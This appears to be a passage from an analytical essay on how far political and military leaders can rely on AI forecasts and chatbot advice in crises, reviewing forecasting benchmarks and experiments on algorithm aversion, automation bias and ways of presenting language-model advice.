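In 2024 Ezra Karger and colleagues at the Forecasting Research Institute launched ForecastBench, which asks models and people the same questions before anyone knows the answers. The models therefore cannot have memorised the answers, as they could have for past crises. In the first results, superforecasters, people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting tournaments, clearly beat every model. By October 2025 the best model, GPT-4.5, scored 0.101 after an adjustment for difficulty, compared with 0.081 for the superforecasters (lower is better). Taking the square roots of these scores gives a typical error of about 32 percentage points for the model and 28 for the superforecasters.

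The institute extrapolated that models would catch up around November 2026, with a plausible range from December 2025 to January 2028. Developers have since released much stronger models, so the best may already have caught up. Specialised systems have also done well in open forecasting contests. One built by the start-up Mantic came eighth in the summer 2025 Metaculus Cup, which had several hundred entrants, most of them human.

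The ForecastBench results are the best evidence that a language model's judgement about world events can deserve a leader's trust, and they are much stronger evidence than a model's agreement with experts in a war game. They apply only partly to a crisis. Many ForecastBench questions come from prediction markets, and several of the highest-scoring entries had the market's forecast in their prompts. A minister facing an unexpected ultimatum has no such forecast. She must also judge a rival who is hiding his plans, a difficulty that doesn't arise in forecasting most of the benchmark's economic series.

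Rare events pose a further problem, because a record on them takes so long to build. Suppose a model gives a 5% chance of war in each of 20 crises, when the true chance is 15%. It has understated the danger by a factor of three. Yet the probability that at most one of the 20 crises ends in war, which is what its forecasts would lead anyone to expect, is

0.85^20 + 20 × 0.15 × 0.85^19 = 18%

So the model would have a nearly one-in-five chance of looking well calibrated after 20 crises, and few governments face that many such crises in a decade.

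### Advice that nobody can score

A recommendation is harder to grade than a forecast because its value depends partly on what would have happened otherwise, which nobody can observe. Suppose a chatbot advises a minister to order a blockade and puts the chance that the neighbouring country then withdraws at 70%. If the chance of withdrawal without a blockade is 50%, the blockade adds only 20 percentage points, and she may not think that worth the risk. If she orders the blockade and the neighbour withdraws, the forecast looks good, but she still does not know whether the blockade was necessary.

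Claims about deterrence have the same difficulty. When a feared attack does not come, the deterrent threat may have worked, or the rival may never have meant to attack, which is why historians still argue about 1983. Historians can sometimes answer questions about intentions decades later, when archives open. Other questions, such as how many soldiers' lives an island is worth, have no factual answer. A chatbot will answer these too, but its record on elections and ceasefires is not evidence that it answers them well.

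Part of a recommendation can usually be turned into forecasts that can be checked soon. For example, the case for a blockade might assume that the neighbour's navy will stay in port until Friday. If the ships sail on Wednesday, the minister learns that the advice relied on a false assumption before she has to act on it.

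## How far people rely on AI advice and what changes it

People sometimes reject correct advice from machines. In 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board. According to *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), the ship's combat system had correctly identified the plane as civilian, but the crew rejected the identification under extreme stress.

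The opposite error happened in 2003, when three people died in two accidents involving American Patriot missiles. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) attribute the accidents partly to faults in the missiles' automated tracking and friend-or-foe systems, and partly to an established practice of leaving the automated settings on.

### Losing faith in a better forecaster

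*Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) reports five studies of when people reject an algorithm. In the first, 361 people acted as business school admissions officers. They read eight facts about a real former applicant, such as test scores and work experience, and predicted how well that student had done compared with classmates.

Some participants first made practice forecasts for 15 applicants and saw their own errors. Others saw only the errors of a statistical model, a third group saw both, and a fourth saw neither. Everyone then chose whether to be paid for their own next ten forecasts or for the model's. They earned a dollar for each forecast within five percentiles of the correct answer.

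In five studies by Dietvorst and colleagues, a forecasting model was consistently more accurate than people. But participants who had seen the model perform were less likely to choose it, even if they had watched it outperform the human forecaster. The researchers concluded that people lose confidence in an algorithm faster than in a person who makes the same mistake.

Other researchers often cite *Algorithm aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) as evidence that people distrust algorithms in general. *Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) objects that participants in that study who had seen no forecasts chose the model more often than the human. The aversion came from watching the model make mistakes. A minister who asks a chatbot whether a rival will mobilise does not first get 15 practice questions with answers, as some participants did, so she may never see the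 errors that would make her more careful.

*Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2016) reports that people will use an imperfect algorithm if they can modify it, even slightly. Chatbot users can object to an answer and get a revised one. If the finding extends to chatbots, this exchange may make users more willing to accept the advice, even when the revision only moves the answer closer to what they already thought.

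### Preferring the algorithm

Logg and colleagues measured how far people move towards advice when only its label changes. In one experiment, 202 people guessed a person's weight from a photograph, saw an estimate of 163 pounds (the true weight was 164) and guessed again. The researchers told some participants that the estimate came from an algorithm and others that it came from people. Both labels were accurate, because the algorithm had averaged other people's guesses.

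People relied more on advice labelled as coming from an algorithm (weight of advice 0.45) than on advice labelled as coming from a person (0.30), a difference of 0.42 standard deviations. They showed the same preference when forecasting song rankings and romantic attraction. Logg and colleagues asked other researchers to predict the result of the attraction experiment, and those researchers expected people to rely more on the human advice.

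Greater reliance on the algorithm was not over-reliance here, because the advice was nearly perfect. If a person's errors and the advisor's are independent, the typical error of the final estimate at a weight of w is

√((1 − w)² × σ_own² + w² × σ_adv²)

If an official typically misses by 20 points and her advisor by 10, giving the advice a weight of 0.30 would reduce her typical error to 14.3 points, and a weight of 0.45 would reduce it to 11.9. If the advisor typically missed by 40 points, raising the weight from 0.30 to 0.45 would increase her error from 18.4 to 21.1 points, which is worse than ignoring the advice.

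In the last of the six experiments, 70 national security experts relied less on algorithmic advice than lay people did, and their estimates were less accurate as a result. This suggests that officials may rely too little on algorithms. But this was one small group, and because the advice was good, any discounting was bound to make their estimates less accurate. The same habit would have protected them if the advice had been bad.

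### Spotting enemy aircraft in nine countries

Horowitz and Kahn used a military task to study how reliance on AI changes with experience of it. About 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia, decided whether aircraft belonged to their own armed forces or an adversary's. The correct answer depended on the shape of the wings and tail.

Participants completed five practice rounds with feedback, then ten rounds in which they had 10 or 7 seconds to look at a partly hidden aircraft. In most of these ten rounds, an "AI algorithm" or a "human analyst" then offered an identification, which was right or wrong at random, and participants could change their answer. The researchers described the advisor as either extensively tested or still in testing.

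People with the least background in AI changed their answer after the algorithm's advice about 20% of the time, compared with 25% for those with a moderate background and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge makes people most prone to automation bias.

The evidence for this is weaker than the curve suggests, because the measure counts every change of answer, including changes from wrong to right. People at the top of the scale may have rejected more bad advice, or they may have ignored more advice, good or bad. Another result favours the first explanation. Among people who had done badly in practice, the share of changes that corrected an error rather than introducing one rose from about 50% to nearly 70% as their background in AI increased.

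The survey dates from 2022, when few people had used a chatbot. If the curve also applies to language models, the fast growth of GenAI.mil is a concern because it gives many staff a little experience at the same time.

### Cadets at West Point

In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave the aircraft task to 236 cadets at the US military academy at West Point. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. The main comparison uses the easier rounds, in which participants could check the advice against the picture.

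Cadets followed wrong advice from the algorithm in 3.9% of these rounds, and the public did so in 9.0%. Only about half of the advice was wrong, so the rates of over-reliance, meaning the share of wrong advice that people followed, were roughly twice as high. After adjusting for age, sex, practice scores and attitudes to AI, these rates were 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the public.

The two groups rejected correct advice at nearly the same rate, in 44.4% and 45.1% of rounds. Kahn and colleagues infer that whatever protected the cadets from bad advice had not made them more willing to accept good advice. These figures probably overstate how often either group rejected advice, because the comparison seems to include nearly all the easy rounds with algorithmic advice, even those in which a cadet had already given the right answer and had no reason to change it. The 236 cadets had five easy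 rounds each, with algorithmic advice in four ninths of them, so there should have been about 524 such rounds, and the comparison contains 516.

Kahn and colleagues think that military education and training with AI may explain the cadets' advantage. The experiment cannot establish this because the training was not randomly assigned. Cadets also had higher practice scores than the public (77% compared with 52%) and took the test three years after the public did, when AI was much more familiar. The adjusted figures account for practice scores but cannot remove every such difference.

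The cadets also responded more than the public to claims about testing. They changed their answer 8.5% of the time when the advisor was described as extensively tested and 4.6% of the time when it was not, while the public hardly distinguished between the two. Giving more weight to a tested advisor makes sense if the claims are true. In the experiment, only the description differed, and the "tested" advisor was wrong as often as the other one.

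### Three ways to present a chatbot's advice

In both aircraft studies, the algorithm named a side and gave no reasons. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2025) tested prose advice from GPT-4o, a language model. The study recruited 400 Americans online. Each participant answered two hard logic questions from a law school admissions test and estimated the number of beans in two jars, first alone and then again after reading the model's advice.

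One group received the model's advice unchanged. For a second, the researchers added a line reminding them to verify the information. A third saw the model's less certain words highlighted, and a fourth saw the reasoning without the final answer, which they had to work out themselves. The table covers the logic questions on which the advice differed from the participant's first answer.

| Form of the advice | Followed wrong advice | Rejected right advice |
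|---|---|---|
| As written | 56% | 34% |
| With a disclaimer | 44% | 29% |
| With uncertain words highlighted | 38% | 48% |
| Without the final answer | 37% | 42% |

The disclaimer, the highlighting and leaving out the answer all reduced over-reliance. The last two also seem to have made people less likely to follow good advice, although the increases in under-reliance were not statistically significant. Only the disclaimer significantly improved the balance between following right and wrong advice.

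Whether such a trade is worth making depends on how good the advisor is. If it is right in a share a of the disagreements, people make the correct choice in this share of them:

advice as written: 0.66a + 0.44(1 − a)

uncertain words highlighted: 0.52a + 0.62(1 − a)

Highlighting is better than plain advice only if the model is right in less than about 56% of disagreements. If it were right in 90% of them, people would choose correctly 64% of the time with plain advice and 53% with highlighting. People might behave differently with a better model, but a measure that makes them reject advice indiscriminately will do more harm as the advice improves.

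The disclaimer is easy to add, but the evidence for it is limited to two logic questions. It did not significantly improve the balance for the jars. Bo and colleagues also warn that people learn to ignore a message that appears under every answer.

In the jar task, leaving the answer out of the advice reduced over-reliance from 85% to 57% but raised under-reliance from 9% to 33%, counting any move towards the advice as reliance. Participants also spent far longer on the advice. Some may have decided that working out the answer was not worth the effort, and a hurried official might decide the same.

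People were also poor judges of whether they had been right to follow or reject the advice. On the logic questions, their confidence rose more after they had chosen wrongly than after they had chosen correctly. So if an official feels more certain after consulting a chatbot, that is little evidence that she used it well.

### Deciding before seeing the advice

Everyone in this experiment had to answer before reading the advice, but those who saw the plain version still followed it 56% of the time when it was wrong. Answering first is therefore not enough to prevent over-reliance. It may still help, since Bo and colleagues think studies without this step can produce artificially high over-reliance, but they could not test this because they had no group that skipped it.

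In 2021 Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos tested several ways to make people think before accepting an AI's suggestion, including having them make their own decision first. Together these methods reduced over-reliance compared with showing an explanation, but participants liked the most effective designs least. Ibrahim and colleagues cite the study as evidence that people who enjoy effortful thinking less are more likely to over-rely on AI.

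Deciding first may also lead people to rely too little on advice. Logg and colleagues cite earlier work in which people who had already made an estimate moved only 30% to 35% of the way towards another person's, when going halfway would usually have been more accurate. A leader who has announced her estimate to the cabinet may find it even harder to change. She could instead write it down privately, along with what evidence would change her mind, so that her staff could look for that evidence in the chatbot's answer.

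### Marking uncertainty and explaining it

Highlighting may have worked badly because it measures the probability of each word rather than the accuracy of the claim. Bo and colleagues coloured a word red if its log probability was below −1, meaning the model had given it less than a 37% chance. Suppose a model would always report that an army has moved, but is equally likely to write "troops", "soldiers" or "forces". Each word has a probability of about 33%, so whichever it writes turns red, even though all three would report the same movement. If the model has learned a false date and gives it a 95% probability, the date is not highlighted.

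An explanation of uncertainty would identify the source of the doubt. An aide can check a statement such as "Two reports disagree about when the convoy left", whereas a word marked in red only warns her that something may be wrong. Sun's (2026) doctoral thesis, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, includes work on explaining the sources of uncertainty in automated fact-checking, and a user study of how evidence and explanations help people check a model's verdict.

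Sun distinguishes between how clear and coherent an explanation seems, how faithful it is, and how much it helps people decide. Staff who read an explanation can judge only its clarity. A ministry that wants to know whether explanations of uncertainty reduce over-reliance would have to count how often staff follow right and wrong answers with and without those explanations.

### Training and time pressure

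*The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (2025), a study of about 2,000 national security officials, found that two minutes of training significantly reduced their overconfidence. This is encouraging because few ministers would take a long course. But the training dealt with officials' own judgments, not advice from AI, and it might well make them rely on AI more.

Suppose an official misses by 20 points but believes that she misses by 10. If her advisor does miss by 10, she will give its advice a weight of 0.5, when the best weight is 0.8. Training that corrects her view of her own accuracy should therefore make her rely on the advice more. That helps if the advisor is good, but it could make matters worse if she also overrates the advisor, so she needs training in where the advisor fails too.

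The effect of time pressure is harder to isolate. In Horowitz and Kahn's experiment, people changed their answers more often in the harder rounds, by about 3.5 percentage points after advice from the algorithm and 4 points after advice from a human analyst. Those rounds differed in both the time allowed and how much of the aircraft was hidden, so the increase may not be due to time pressure.

Relying more on an advisor when time is short can also be sensible. If haste doubles an official's typical error from 20 points to 40 and her advisor's stays at 10, the best weight to give its advice rises from 0.8 to 0.94. But she also has less time to notice when a particular answer is wrong. A rule such as "always check the sources" will probably fail then unless someone on her staff already has the job of checking them.

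### From paid volunteers to a leader in a crisis

Bo and colleagues' participants typically spent less than ten minutes on the whole experiment. They earned $1.28, plus an average bonus of seven cents for correct answers. They could not ask the model a follow-up question or consult anyone else. A leader has far more reason to be careful and has staff who can open the sources, so her over-reliance could be much lower than 56%.

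Other differences suggest the opposite. Participants in the easier aircraft rounds could see the wings and tail for themselves, but a minister cannot see a rival's intentions. She may also have to act before events show whether the advice was right.

The experiments also used advice that was wrong roughly half the time, far more often than a good advisor would be. In a 2016 review that Kahn and colleagues cite, David Lyell and Enrico Coiera found that people made more automation bias errors with a consistently accurate system than with one whose accuracy varied. This may be because people stop looking for errors when they rarely find any.

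A more accurate advisor can still do less damage overall, because it gives people bad advice less often. But its few remaining errors may concern the most unusual events, when a minister most needs someone to be sceptical.

The laboratory rates are therefore a poor guide to how often a leader would follow bad advice. The trade-off between over-reliance and under-reliance is more likely to hold in a crisis, because it appeared even when people had time to read and money at stake, and a crisis makes checking harder. A ministry that adds warnings to its chatbot should count how often its staff reject good advice as well as how often they follow bad advice.

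### Comparing a chatbot with a numerical model

None of these experiments gave some officials a chatbot's advice and others a numerical model's advice on the same question. Kahn and colleagues describe theirs as the first direct experimental evidence on automation bias in a military population, but all their participants saw the same kind of bare identification. Comparing Logg's experiment on estimating body weight with Bo's on jars of beans can't show which kind of advice people rely on more, because the tasks, the participants and the quality of the advice all differed.

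A fair test would give two groups of officials the same crisis, recommendation and errors. One group would see a figure with its inputs and range, and the other would see a paragraph from a chatbot. Officials would record an estimate and their confidence in it before and after seeing the advice, and researchers would note what the officials checked. A third group could question the chatbot freely, because a fixed paragraph can't be used to test the effects of sycophancy or follow-up questions.

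Such a test would need many officials. Suppose over-reliance were 56% with one advisor and 44% with the other, the same gap that the disclaimer produced. To have an 80% chance of detecting it, with one wrong recommendation per person, each group would need about

2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.25 / 0.12² = 272 people

or 544 for two groups, nearly eight times as many as the national security experts in Logg's experiment. Researchers could manage with fewer by giving each official several wrong recommendations, but officials who noticed a run of errors would soon become more suspicious than they are at work.
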